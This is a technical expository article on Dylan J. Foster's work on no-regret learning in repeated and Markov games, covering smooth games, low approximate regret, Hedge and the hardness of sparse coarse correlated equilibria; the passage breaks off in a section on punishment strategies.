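# Dylan J. Foster on learning in games and the hardness of multi-agent equilibrium learning

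## Repeated games, regret and equilibrium

Dylan J. Foster works on machine learning theory, particularly algorithms that make decisions and learn from the results. Two of his papers, seven years apart, concern settings where several players share an environment and each runs its own learning algorithm to improve only its own payoff. The main question is whether the group reaches acceptable joint behaviour and, if so, how fast.

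Foster, Li and colleagues (2016) showed in *Learning in Games* that many ordinary learning algorithms have a property they named low approximate regret. When players use such algorithms to play the same "smooth" game repeatedly, their total cost quickly comes close to a known guarantee. Smooth games are a large class that includes routing problems and many auctions. Foster was then at Cornell University, and his co-authors were Zhiyuan Li, Thodoris Lykouris, Karthik Sridharan (his doctoral adviser) and Éva Tardos.

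Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023) proved in *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* that, under standard complexity assumptions, no efficient algorithm can keep every independent player's regret small in games whose state changes as the players act. Their proof uses "sparse" equilibria, which mix only a small number of independent strategies. By then Foster had moved to Microsoft Research, while Noah Golowich was at MIT and Sham Kakade at Harvard. Foster is now a principal researcher at Microsoft, according to Microsoft Research's *Dylan Foster* page.

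The two papers use mostly the same terms but different notation. For example, n is the number of players in the first paper and the number of actions in the second. From here on, n is the number of players, d the number of actions per player, T the number of rounds or episodes, and H the number of steps per episode.

### Regret and the Hedge algorithm

In a one-shot normal-form game, each of n players simultaneously picks one of d actions and receives a payoff that depends on everyone's choice. A player may also randomise using a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over its actions. In a repeated game, the players play the same normal-form game T times and may change their mixed strategies after every round.

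To judge how well a player has learned, one needs something to compare it with. The best possible action in every single round is too much to ask, because opponents can be unpredictable. Regret uses a more modest yardstick, the best single action in hindsight. Write p_t for the players' mixed strategies in round t, p_t(−i) for the same list without player i, and u_i for player i's expected payoff. Then

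Reg_i = max over actions a of Σ_t u_i(a, p_t(−i)) − Σ_t u_i(p_t).

A player with regret 50 after 1,000 rounds would have earned an average of 0.05 more per round by playing the best single action throughout. An algorithm is no-regret if this average tends to zero as the number of rounds T grows. Total regret may still grow forever, as long as it grows more slowly than T. Regret is calculated with the opponents' moves held fixed, although real opponents might have responded differently if the player had acted differently.

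The standard no-regret algorithm is Hedge. It works with costs between 0 and 1 instead of payoffs, which changes nothing but the sign. Hedge starts with equal weight on all d actions. Let c_t(a) be what action a cost, or would have cost, in round t. After the round Hedge updates

w_{t+1}(a) ∝ w_t(a) · exp(−η c_t(a)),

where η > 0 is the learning rate and the symbol ∝ means that Hedge rescales the weights to add up to one. It then draws its next action from these weights. Expensive actions fade, cheap ones gain, and none ever disappears completely.

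The regret bound takes only a few lines. Leave out the rescaling, start every weight at 1, and watch the sum of the weights, which begins at d. A round in which Hedge has expected cost m multiplies that sum by at most exp(−η(1−η)m). On the other hand, the sum can never drop below the weight of the best action alone, which after T rounds is exp(−ηC*) if that action's total cost is C*. Let M be Hedge's own total expected cost. Putting the two facts together and taking logarithms gives

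M − C* ≤ ηM + (log d)/η.

Foster and colleagues derive the same inequality from a general optimisation method, mirror descent. Since M is at most T, choosing η = √(log d / T) keeps the regret below 2√(T log d). With 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 303, or 0.03 per round. With a hundred times as many rounds, it would fall to 0.003 per round. The bound depends on the number of actions only through its logarithm, so Hedge works well with many actions, provided that the learner observes the loss of every action and can store the weights.

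This bound holds whether the opponents are learning, playing a fixed strategy or trying to do harm. No algorithm can guarantee average regret better than order 1/√T against a true adversary. But players who all run learning algorithms are not adversaries in that sense, so faster rates may be possible.

### Nash equilibria and coarse correlated equilibria

A Nash equilibrium is a set of independent mixed strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by deviating alone.

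A coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) drops the independence requirement. It is a probability distribution over joint play in which no player would do better by committing to a different strategy before seeing anything drawn from the distribution. An ε-CCE allows gains of up to ε. Every Nash equilibrium is a CCE, but so are some distributions that independent players could not produce. Suppose two drivers meet at a crossing. A driver who goes while the other waits earns 1, a driver who waits earns 0, and if both go, each loses 10. A traffic light that lets one or the other go with equal probability gives each driver 0.5 on average. A driver who decided beforehand to ignore the light and always go would average −4.5, and one who always waited would get 0. The light's distribution is therefore a CCE, although two drivers randomizing independently could not produce it.

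Matching pennies shows that play can form a CCE even when no single round is a Nash equilibrium. Two players each show heads or tails. If the coins match, player 1 gets +1 and player 2 gets −1; if they differ, the payoffs are reversed. No single pair of actions is a Nash equilibrium, because the loser would rather have shown the other side. If the players go through all four pairs in four rounds (heads–heads, heads–tails, tails–heads, tails–tails), each wins twice and loses twice, for a total payoff of zero. Against the same moves by the opponent, either player would also have totalled zero by showing heads every time or tails every time. Neither player has any regret, so the uniform mixture of the four pairs is a CCE.

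(As a single distribution, this mixture happens to coincide with the game's only Nash equilibrium, in which both players toss fair coins. Matching pennies is a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, and two-player games of that kind are unusually well behaved.)

In every game, the average of play over T rounds is an ε-CCE if and only if every player's regret is at most εT. The average of play is the distribution obtained by drawing a round t uniformly at random from the T rounds and playing that round's mixed strategies. Under this distribution, player i earns (1/T) Σ_t u_i(p_t). If player i instead commits to action a while the others follow the distribution, it earns (1/T) Σ_t u_i(a, p_t(−i)). The most player i can gain by committing is therefore exactly Reg_i / T, which is at most ε if and only if player i's regret is at most εT.

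The average of play is the equilibrium, but the strategies in any single round, including the last, may be far from equilibrium. A CCE guarantees only that no player gains by committing to a different strategy, and the outcome can still be poor for everyone. The 2016 paper therefore assumes smoothness, a condition on the game itself, to bound the total cost.

### Why a Nash equilibrium is the harder target

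Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium, but his proof rests on a fixed-point theorem and gives no efficient way to find one. Linear programming finds an equilibrium in polynomial time for two-player zero-sum games, but finding one in general games is PPAD-hard. PPAD stands for "Polynomial Parity Argument in a Directed graph" (Chen, Deng and Teng, 2007, *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria*) and is a class of search problems that always have a solution.

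The model problem for PPAD is End-of-the-Line. Its input includes a small circuit that computes the neighbours of any node in a directed graph, which can have exponentially many nodes. Each node has at most one incoming and one outgoing edge. The input also includes a node where a path begins, and the task is to find another node where some path begins or ends. Such a node must exist because the first path has to stop somewhere, but following that path may take exponentially long. A problem is PPAD-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would solve every problem in PPAD efficiently, and PPAD-complete if it is also in PPAD.

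Chen and colleagues proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete even with only two players. Their result also covers approximate equilibria, namely ε-Nash equilibria with ε = d^(−c) for any constant c > 0.

Finding an approximate equilibrium is somewhat easier when the required accuracy is fixed and does not shrink as the game grows. An algorithm by Lipton, Markakis and Mehta takes time d^(O(log d)), which is more than polynomial but far less than exponential. Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, showed that for some constant ε no algorithm can do much better, assuming the exponential time hypothesis for PPAD, which holds that End-of-the-Line needs nearly exponential time. Polynomial-time algorithms exist for cruder approximations. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium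 with Constantly Many Players*, put the best such guarantee for two players at about ε = 0.31, which is loose when all payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

Most complexity theorists believe that PPAD-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, but nobody has proved it, and a proof would also settle whether P equals NP. The exponential time hypothesis for PPAD is a stronger assumption. In 2026, preprints by OpenAI and by Anthropic's Claude reported refutations of the ordinary exponential time hypothesis, which concerns the logic problem 3-SAT. Deng and colleagues point out that the new algorithms save only polylogarithmic factors in the exponent, which the PPAD version already allows, so it still stands for now.

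Computing a CCE doesn't require this caution. If every player runs Hedge, T = 4 log d / ε² rounds are enough for an ε-CCE. With ε = 0.01, that is roughly 92,000 rounds for 10 actions and 276,000 for 1,000 actions. No player has to know the others' payoffs, or even how many other players there are. A correlated equilibrium is stricter than a CCE because each player must have no reason to deviate even after learning which action the distribution recommends to it. Cheval, Horn and colleagues (2026), in *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD*, recall that linear programming finds such an equilibrium in polynomial time when the game is given as a complete payoff table.

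### Games with changing states

A Markov game models situations in which players' actions can affect what happens later. It has a finite set of S states and runs for H steps. At each step the players see the current state and choose actions simultaneously. The state and joint action determine each player's reward and the probabilities of the next state. One run through the H steps is an episode, and the players learn over T episodes. A normal-form game is the special case with one state and one step.

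A player now needs a policy, a rule for choosing actions throughout the episode. A Markov policy depends only on the current step and state. A history-dependent policy may use all the states the player has seen so far in the episode, along with its own past actions and rewards. Either kind may randomise. When the players randomise independently, their joint policy is a product policy. Independent learners always play a product policy within an episode, because they share no source of randomness.

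Foster and colleagues define regret over policies instead of actions. They compare what a player earned over the T episodes with what the best fixed policy, which may depend on history, would have earned in hindsight. The earlier proof that no-regret play and CCE are equivalent still applies.

Running Hedge with each policy treated as one action in a huge normal-form game is impractical, because Hedge has to store and update a weight for every policy. In a small game with 10 states, 10 steps and 2 actions per player, a deterministic Markov policy picks one of 2 actions at each of 100 combinations of step and state, so there are 2^100 such policies, about 10^30. No computer can hold that many weights. The regret bound would remain manageable, because it depends on the logarithm of the number of policies, which is SH log d for S states, H steps and d actions, or about 69 in this game.

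Foster and colleagues calculate that the logarithm of the number of history-dependent policies exceeds (Sd)^(H−1), which makes even the regret bound useless. In the small example that is 20^9, or about 500 billion, and Hedge's guarantee is vacuous until the number of episodes exceeds that figure. Games described as a tree of moves have a similar problem, because their normal form can be exponentially larger than the tree. Cheval and colleagues show that, for these games, finding an exact correlated equilibrium of the normal form is in PPAD, which leaves open whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists.

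An efficient method would have to exploit the structure of the Markov game instead of listing policies. Its guarantee would also have to be weaker than Hedge's, because earlier work had shown that achieving low regret against arbitrary opponents in Markov games is intractable, both in computing time and in the number of episodes. Foster and colleagues therefore consider only self-play. They ask whether an efficient algorithm can give every player vanishing average regret when all players run it independently.

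## Fast convergence from low approximate regret

The 2016 paper studies how quickly learning players reduce the group's total cost in repeated normal-form games. Its guarantee applies to smooth games, where there is a limit on how much selfish play can raise that cost.

### Smooth games and the price of anarchy

Let s be a joint action, meaning one action for each player. Player i then pays cost_i(s), a number between 0 and 1, and the group pays C(s), the sum of these costs. Let s* be the joint action with the lowest total cost, and call that cost Opt. Finally, write (s*_i, s_−i) for the joint action in which player i alone switches to its part of s* while the others stick to s. A game is (λ, μ)-smooth, with μ below 1, if for all s and s*

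Σ_i cost_i(s*_i, s_−i) ≤ λ C(s*) + μ C(s).

The left side is the sum of the costs each player would have if it alone switched to its part of the optimal plan. If the group's total cost C(s) is far above the optimum, this sum is smaller than C(s), so at least one player would lower its cost by switching.

Suppose two players in a load-balancing game each choose one of two bins. A player's loss is 0.5 if it is alone in its bin and 1 if it shares. The optimum puts them in different bins, so Opt = 1. If both choose the left bin, their total loss is 2. The player whose optimal bin is the left one would stay there and still lose 1, while the other would lose 0.5 by moving right, so the left side of the inequality is 1.5. The inequality holds with λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3, since the right side is then 7/3.

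These values of λ and μ work for every congestion game with affine costs, where players choose resources such as roads and each resource's cost rises linearly with its number of users.

This inequality bounds the price of anarchy. At a Nash equilibrium no player i gains by switching to s*_i, so C(s) is at most the left side of the inequality. Hence C(s) ≤ λ Opt + μ C(s), which rearranges to C(s) ≤ λ/(1−μ) · Opt. The factor is 2.5 for affine congestion games and 4/3 for the version with a continuum of tiny players, such as drivers in heavy traffic. Auctions satisfy a similar condition for utilities, which gives factors of about 1.58 for first-price item auctions and 2 for all-pay auctions.

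The same argument works for the average cost of no-regret players, because they too gain almost nothing by switching to a fixed action. Faster learning cannot improve the factor λ/(1−μ) in the worst case; *Equilibria under Dynamic Benchmark Consistency in Non-Stationary Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) lists affine congestion games among those for which the smoothness guarantee is tight under no-regret play. But better algorithms can bring the group to that guarantee sooner. With Hedge's ordinary regret bound, the excess over λ/(1−μ) · Opt shrinks like n√(log d / T).

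### A looser benchmark

Foster and colleagues get a faster rate by asking slightly less of each player. A learning algorithm has low approximate regret, with parameters ε and A, if its total expected cost M satisfies

(1−ε) M ≤ (total cost of any fixed strategy) + A/ε.

Hedge's regret proof gives this property with little extra work. The proof bounds the player's total cost M minus the best action's total cost by ηM + (log d)/η. Moving ηM to the left and setting η = ε gives the definition with A = log d. The ordinary regret bound needs a learning rate that shrinks as T grows. Foster and colleagues instead treat ηM as a fixed percentage of the player's own cost, so the learning rate can stay constant and the additive error (log d)/ε does not grow with T.

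Many other algorithms have low approximate regret. Some have "small-loss" regret bounds of the form √(M·A), which are low when the player's cost is low. Since √(M·A) ≤ εM + A/ε for every positive ε, these algorithms have low approximate regret for all ε at once, a property Foster and colleagues call strong low approximate regret. Hedge also has this property if it tunes its learning rate as it runs. Algorithms with the strong property also keep their ordinary regret to order √T against arbitrary opponents, a guarantee that plain Hedge with a fixed learning rate lacks.

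### From individual costs to the total

Suppose every player in a (λ, μ)-smooth game has low approximate regret with the same ε and A, and ε < 1−μ. Let s_t be the joint action that the players draw in round t, and let E denote the average over their random choices. Compare player i with the fixed action s*_i:

(1−ε) Σ_t E[cost_i(s_t)] ≤ Σ_t E[cost_i(s*_i, s_t(−i))] + A/ε.

Adding this up over the n players turns the left side into total cost:

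(1−ε) Σ_t E[C(s_t)] ≤ Σ_t E[Σ_i cost_i(s*_i, s_t(−i))] + nA/ε.

Smoothness bounds the inner sum in every round:

(1−ε) Σ_t E[C(s_t)] ≤ λT·Opt + μ Σ_t E[C(s_t)] + nA/ε.

Moving the μ term to the left and dividing by T(1−μ−ε) gives the paper's Proposition 1:

(1/T) Σ_t E[C(s_t)] ≤ λ/(1−μ−ε) · Opt + nA / (Tε(1−μ−ε)).

The players don't need to know s*. Only the proof uses it, as one of the fixed actions against which their algorithms already have low approximate regret.

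The table compares two choices of ε with Hedge's ordinary √T bound for an affine congestion game with 10 players, 8 actions each and 10,000 rounds, with costs rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The last two columns give the guaranteed average total cost for two values of Opt.

| Guarantee | Factor on Opt | Additive term | Opt = 1 | Opt = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.1 | 2.94 | 0.037 | 2.98 | 0.33 |
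| ε = 0.01 | 2.54 | 0.317 | 2.85 | 0.57 |
| Ordinary √T bound | 2.50 | 0.433 | 2.93 | 0.68 |

With ε = 0.1, the guarantee converges at rate 1/T to 2.94 times the optimum, and with ε = 0.01 to 2.54 times. To approach the exact price of anarchy of 2.5, the players have to lower ε further as T grows, which raises the additive term. With the best choice of ε, the excess over 2.5 · Opt is of order √(Opt · n · log d / T), so it shrinks at the usual 1/√T rate.

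This excess is smaller than the ordinary n√(log d / T) by a factor of √(Opt/n), where Opt/n is the average player's cost at the optimum. If that cost is 0.01, the excess shrinks about tenfold, ignoring constants. If it is 0.5, the excess shrinks by only about 30%. The gain is large only when the average cost at the optimum is low, for example on a road network where traffic could flow freely but might also jam badly. Players with the strong property get the benefit of the best ε without knowing Opt.

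Foster and colleagues also prove a version that holds with high probability, not just on average. Because costs lie between 0 and 1, the variance of a player's cost in a round is at most its mean, so chance typically shifts the player's total cost by about the square root of that total. The bound's multiplicative slack can cover this variation too, but the constants are much worse. In the example with ε = 0.1, allowing a 1% chance of failure raises the factor from 2.94 to 3.44 and the additive term from 0.037 to about 1.4.

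### What the players get to see

Foster and colleagues set out to improve a result from a year earlier. In *Fast Convergence of Regularized Learning in Games*, Syrgkanis, Luo and colleagues (2015) reached the exact price of anarchy, with no ε, at a rate of n² log d / T. They used "optimistic" algorithms, of which Optimistic Hedge is the standard example. These algorithms count the most recent round twice, as a forecast of the next one.

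For such an algorithm, regret is at most a constant, plus a term that grows when the player's payoffs change from round to round, minus a term that grows when the player changes its strategy. One player's expected payoffs change only because the other players change their strategies. So when Syrgkanis and colleagues add up all players' regrets, the negative terms cancel the positive ones if the learning rate is small enough. The sum then stays below a constant however long the game lasts.

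In the ten-player example, the constants from Syrgkanis and colleagues give a guarantee of 2.5 · Opt + 0.056, which is better than the ε = 0.1 guarantee unless Opt is below about 0.04. The newer bound is better for large groups because its additive term grows with n rather than n². With 100 players and everything else unchanged, the additive term would be about 0.37 in the newer bound and 6.2 in the older one. Syrgkanis and colleagues can also get a rate linear in n, but then the approximation factor for affine congestion games becomes four times worse.

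The more important difference is the feedback. Syrgkanis and colleagues assume expected feedback, meaning that after each round a player learns each action's average cost over the opponents' mixed strategies. Real players rarely see their opponents' probabilities. Even if they did, a general game with 10 players and 8 actions each has 8^9 combinations of opponents' actions to average over, about 134 million. Low approximate regret requires only realised feedback, which is the cost of each action given what the opponents actually did. With this feedback, Hedge's update takes time proportional to d, the number of actions.

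The load-balancing game shows why the two kinds of feedback are not interchangeable. Suppose both players start by choosing a bin with a fair coin. Under expected feedback, each bin costs 0.75 on average, so an optimistic algorithm stays at the uniform distribution forever and has zero regret measured by expected costs. But by chance, the opponent's actual coin tosses will land on one bin more often. Over 10,000 rounds, always choosing the other bin would typically have lowered the total cost by about 20, and this regret grows like √T. The cancellation of Syrgkanis and colleagues cannot remove it, because the realised costs keep fluctuating even though neither player's strategy changes.

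The 2016 argument does not depend on slow, predictable changes, since Hedge's inequality holds for every sequence of costs. In this game the uniform player's total cost over the 10,000 rounds is about 7,500, so with ε = 0.1 the bound allows an extra 750, far more than the chance fluctuations of 20. The example also gives a fair idea of how much slack the looser benchmark contains.

### Bandit feedback and changing populations

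Under bandit feedback, a player sees only the cost of the action it took. Proposition 1 still applies if the player's algorithm has low approximate regret, but Exp3, the most common bandit algorithm, does not seem to have it. Foster and colleagues designed a new algorithm that, after playing action a with probability w(a) and observing its cost c(a), estimates the cost of a as c(a)/w(a) and the cost of every other action as zero. These estimates are correct on average, but they can be very large when the algorithm plays an action that had a low probability.

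To control them, the algorithm replaces the entropy function in Hedge with a logarithmic barrier, −Σ log w(a). The played action's new weight is w(a)/(1 + ηc(a) + νw(a)), and every other action a′ gets w(a′)/(1 + νw(a′)), where ν makes the weights sum to one. The regret analysis now multiplies each estimate by its action's probability, which leaves only the observed cost. The error in each round is then again a small percentage of the player's cost.

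This gives A of order d log T, compared with log d for Hedge with full information. In the running example with ε = 0.1, the additive term rises about thirtyfold, to 1.1. The older GREEN algorithm has the same dependence on d and T but handles only costs. The log-barrier method also works for utilities, so bidders in an auction could use it.

In the second extension, each player is replaced in each round with probability p by a newcomer whose costs and actions may be different. The optimal plan now shifts over time, and plain Hedge adapts slowly because an action that was bad for long enough has almost no weight left. Noisy Hedge fixes this by mixing in the uniform distribution with weight 1/T after each update. No action's probability can then fall below 1/(dT), and recovering from a shift adds only about log(dT)/ε to the regret.

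How much turnover is tolerable? Let γ be the minimum cost per player and κ the expected number of players whose part in a near-optimal plan changes when one player is replaced. Each round brings about pnκ changes, which cost pnκ log(dT)/ε. Since the optimum is at least γn, this stays below a fraction ε of it if

p ≤ ε²γ / (κ log(dT)).

The earlier limit from Lykouris, Syrgkanis and Tardos had γ² in place of γ, so the new limit is higher by a factor of 1/γ, though still strict. With ε = γ = 0.1 and κ = 1, and ignoring constants, ten players with eight actions could have about nine replacements in 10,000 rounds, compared with about one under the earlier limit. Noisy Hedge is also simpler than the earlier algorithm, whose memory use grows with the number of rounds.

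### Constant regret in 2026

Later research mostly returned to expected feedback and studied how small each player's regret can be. A constant sum of regrets does not bound each player's regret, because one player's large negative regret can offset another's large positive regret. Syrgkanis and colleagues had only been able to bound individual regret by order T^(1/4). In 2021, Daskalakis, Fishelson and Golowich, the last of whom also co-authored the 2023 hardness paper, improved this to a power of log T for Optimistic Hedge. *Cautious Optimism* (Soleymani, Piliouras and Farina, 2025) reached log T while also keeping the sum constant, by slowing the learning of players whose regret becomes too negative.

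In August and September 2026, three papers removed the dependence on T from the regret bounds. *Constant Individual Regret in General Games* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026) proves a bound of order n^21 · log⁴ d for every player. *Constant regret in general games via higher-order optimism* (Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos, 2026) independently obtains n³ log² d. Both use forecasts that become more elaborate as the number of players grows. *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games* (Soleymani and Piliouras, 2026) uses only the previous round to forecast and bounds each player's regret by 96√n(2 + log d).

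For 10 players with 8 actions each, this bound is about 1,240 for any number of rounds. Hedge's worst-case bound of 2√(T log d) is lower for roughly the first 184,000 rounds. *Optimal Regret Lower Bounds in Matrix Games* (2026) proves that the dependence on log d is necessary for deterministic learning rules, which cannot do better than order log d even in two-player zero-sum games with equal numbers of actions. Whether √n is also necessary remains open.

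Plain Optimistic Hedge is more fragile. Ha (2026), in *A Horizon-Independent Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*, showed that its regret can also stay bounded for all T, but the proof does not establish how the bound depends on the size of the game. Dagan, Eisen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*, then found a bound of order d log d for two players and exponential growth in d for some three-player games. In their three-player construction, two players cycle so quickly that the third player's forecasts are always out of phase with their play. The third player's regret then grows in proportion to T unless the learning rate is exponentially small.

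Optimistic Hedge nevertheless has low approximate regret, with A = 8 log d. The two results are compatible because approximate regret allows for ε times the player's own total cost, which also grows in proportion to T. So, at least for this algorithm with a fixed learning rate, a player can meet the looser benchmark and still have large ordinary regret.

The 2026 bounds add fairly little for total cost, because the 2015 bound on the sum of regrets was already constant. Summing Soleymani and Piliouras's bound over all players gives order n^1.5 · log d, which grows more slowly than the 2015 bound's n² log d. But with the published constants and 8 actions per player, it is smaller only for nearly 9,000 players or more.

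These papers also do not replace the 2016 result on realised feedback, because they all assume that players observe exact expected payoffs. Abbadi and colleagues write that without this assumption, standard lower bounds rule out constant regret except in very special cases. Soleymani and Piliouras list bandit and noisy feedback as open problems. In the bounds that *No Coin Left Behind* (2026) gives for two-player games, moving from regret over mixed strategies to regret over the actions actually drawn adds a term of order √(T log d), for a fixed failure probability. Against arbitrary opponents, *Adversarial Learning in Games with Bandit Feedback* (2026) gets logarithmic rates in zero-sum games only by switching to a weaker benchmark, based on what a player could guarantee with a single fixed action.

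## Why no-regret learning is hard in Markov games

Foster and colleagues showed in 2023 that, under standard complexity assumptions, no efficient algorithm run independently by all players of a Markov game can guarantee each of them sublinear (that is, vanishing average) regret against the best history-dependent policy. Efficient means that the running time is polynomial in the size of the game. Each player sees only the states and its own actions and rewards. The result holds even if the designer of the algorithm knows the whole game.

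### The barrier against arbitrary opponents

The restriction to self-play comes from earlier hardness results for arbitrary opponents. Bai, Jin and Yu (2020), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play*, linked that case to learning parity with noise. In this problem, the learner sees random bit strings, each labeled by whether a secret subset of the bit positions contains an odd number of ones, and must find the subset even though some labels are wrong. If every label were correct, the learner could do this by solving linear equations. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method that works with the errors, and some encryption schemes rely on there being none.

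An opponent in a Markov game can encode a parity-with-noise problem in its play by making later actions depend on a secret combination of earlier events. Bai and colleagues showed that any polynomial-time algorithm with sublinear regret against every opponent would also solve that problem. This holds even with two states and two actions per player. An opponent that ignores the learner and follows a list of Markov policies fixed in advance, one per episode, is just as hard to play against.

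The problem would remain even with unlimited computing power. Erez, Lancewicki and colleagues (2022), in *Regret Minimization and Convergence to Equilibria in General-sum Markov Games*, cite a lower bound on regret of order min(√(2^H · T), T) for zero-sum games with unknown transitions, where H is the number of steps per episode and T is the number of episodes. Up to constants, regret therefore grows in proportion to T until T exceeds 2^H, which is about a million episodes for H = 20 and about a trillion for H = 40.

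Learners do better when they can see their opponents' policies. Liu, Wang and Jin (2022), in *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents*, obtained regret of order √T when opponents reveal their policies after each episode, provided that either the opponents' policies or the benchmark policies come from a small class. For settings where opponents don't reveal their policies, other researchers have turned to weaker benchmarks. For example, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games*, refine one that compares the learner with the value of a Nash equilibrium instead of the best policy in hindsight.

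As Erez and colleagues point out, these results leave open whether no-regret learning is hard in self-play. They rely on opponents that can play arbitrarily, whereas the fast rates of optimistic algorithms in normal-form games show that other learners can be easier to face.

### Sparse equilibria

Foster and colleagues prove hardness for a simpler task, which they call SparseCCE. Given a full description of a Markov game, a number T and an accuracy ε, the task is to find T product policies whose uniform mixture is an ε-CCE. To play the mixture, the players draw one of the T policies at random and follow it for the whole episode.

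Any no-regret run solves SparseCCE, because independent learners play one product policy per episode and the average of their play is an approximate CCE. SparseCCE also allows a central computer that knows every payoff to choose all T policies together. If the problem is intractable even for such a computer, independent no-regret learning is intractable too.

A solution always exists, even with T = 1 and ε = 0, because a Nash equilibrium of the Markov game is a single product policy. Without the limit on T, backward induction finds a CCE efficiently, as Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026) recall in *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games*. It computes a CCE at every state of the last step, uses the resulting values to do the same one step earlier, and so on. However, the players then need a new joint random draw at every step. If each draw has two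 outcomes, writing the result as a mixture of product policies can take 2^H of them.

### Matching pennies over ten steps

Repeated matching pennies shows why mixing only a small number of policies is a problem. In the one-shot game, the uniform mixture of the four action pairs is a CCE. Now let an episode have H = 10 rounds, with rewards scaled to +0.1 or −0.1 per round, and consider an equal mixture of four policies, each of which repeats a different action pair for the whole episode. A player who follows the mixture is equally likely to win all ten rounds or lose all ten, and so averages zero.

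This mixture is not a CCE. A player can show either side at step 1 and look at the opponent's coin, which will stay the same for the rest of the episode. The player then wins every round from step 2 on. Step 1 is worth zero on average and the other nine steps together are worth 0.9, so the player gains 0.9 by deviating. If the players cycled through the four policies for 1,000 episodes, each would have a regret of 900. No Markov policy would have gained anything, because the deviation depends on remembering step 1.

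The players could prevent this by tossing fair coins at every step, which is the Nash equilibrium. They could also mix so many policies that ten steps are too few to tell them apart. For each of the 1,024 possible sequences of heads and tails, one policy in the mixture has player 1 show that sequence and player 2 show it with the last five coins turned over. The coins match five times and differ five times, so both players earn zero. The next coin is always equally likely to be heads or tails to a player watching the other's coins. This mixture is an exact CCE, and none of its policies ever plays a Nash equilibrium, but it uses 2^H policies.

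### From a sparse CCE to a Nash equilibrium

Foster and colleagues turn this example into a general proof. They start from any two-player normal-form game with d actions per player and build a Markov game that repeats it about d/2 times. After each round, the Markov game moves to a state that records the two actions, then returns to its starting state. It therefore has d² + 1 states and lasts about d steps, and both players can see everything that has happened.

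In the first version of the proof, the T policies must be Markov, although a deviating player may use history. Every round begins in the same state, so each policy fixes the two players' mixed strategies for all rounds in advance. A deviating player knows the list of T policies but not which one the random draw selected. If it knew which, it could best respond to the opponent's strategy in every round.

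Vovk's aggregating algorithm, a standard method in online learning, gives the player a good enough substitute. It starts with weight 1/T on each policy. After every round, it multiplies each policy's weight by the probability that policy assigned to the opponent's latest action, then rescales the weights to sum to one. Its prediction for the next round is the weighted average of the opponent's T possible strategies. This is Bayes' rule with a uniform prior. It is also Hedge with learning rate 1, where a policy that assigned probability p to the observed action has loss log(1/p).

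The product of the probabilities that the predictions assign to the opponent's actual actions equals the average, over the T policies, of the probability that each policy assigns to the whole sequence. The true policy is one of the T, so this average is at least 1/T times the probability under the true policy. The predictions' total log loss therefore exceeds the true policy's by at most log T over the entire episode, however long it lasts.

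Let δ_h be the total variation distance between the prediction and the opponent's true strategy in round h, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any set of actions. Pinsker's inequality, a standard link between logarithmic loss and this distance, shows that the squares of δ_h add up to at most log T in expectation. Over H rounds, the average error is then at most

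√(log T / H).

With T = 10⁶ policies and H = 10⁴ rounds, this is about 0.04. The player only needs to predict the opponent's actions, and may never find out which policy is in use, for instance if two are identical.

Suppose none of the T policies plays an approximate Nash equilibrium in any round. In every round, at least one player could gain some minimum amount by best responding to the other's true strategy. With payoffs between 0 and 1, best responding to the prediction instead reduces this gain by at most 2δ_h. If the average prediction error is small enough, at least one player gains more than ε over the episode by using Vovk's algorithm, so the mixture cannot be an ε-CCE.

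Therefore, every sparse ε-CCE contains a policy that plays an approximate Nash equilibrium at some step and state. An algorithm can find this equilibrium by trying every policy and round, checking each pair of strategies against all d actions of each player.

The precise statement is Theorem 3.2 of the paper. Let g bound the size of the Markov game: its number of states, steps and actions per player, and the number of bits in any reward or probability. Suppose that

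T < exp(ε²√g / 32).

Then any algorithm that solves the problem for two-player Markov games of size up to g also yields a 4ε-Nash equilibrium of any two-player normal-form game with about √g/2 actions. The extra work is polynomial in g, T and the algorithm's running time. (The last step of the published proof treats the two players' combined gain as one player's gain. Correcting this gives 6ε instead of 4ε, which does not affect the conclusion.)

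If PPAD ≠ P, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve the problem with T = g^C and ε = g^(−1/C), for any constant C > 4. Efficient algorithms therefore cannot achieve any regret bound of the form "a polynomial in g times T^(1−c)" with a constant c > 0, including the usual √T. Under the exponential time hypothesis for PPAD, there is even a fixed accuracy that no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve.

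These results describe how difficulty grows with the size of the game. For T = 10⁶ and ε = 0.01, the condition on T holds only if g is above about 2 × 10¹³. The theorem therefore does not show that learners will do badly in any particular game of moderate size.

*Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar, 2026) extended the two-player result to games that never end and in which each step counts γ times as much as the one before, for a fixed γ < 1. Their game plays the H rounds and then stays in a final state forever. Because late rounds count for so little, H can grow only like log g. For polynomially large T, the prediction error then stays at a small constant. The proof therefore requires Nash equilibria to be hard to compute even to constant accuracy, so they assume the exponential time hypothesis for PPAD and not just PPAD ≠ P.

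### Punishment and the kibitzer

This proof fails for history-dependent policies because they can punish a player who deviates. In ten-round matching pennies, suppose player 1 always shows heads while player 2 alternates between heads and tails, so each wins five rounds and earns zero. If either player departs from this plan, the other tosses fair coins for the rest of the episode. Player 1 can still deviate to win a round it was supposed to lose, but it gains at most 0.2 in total. Player 2 can gain at most 0.1. With 100 rounds, these maximum gains are ten times smaller.

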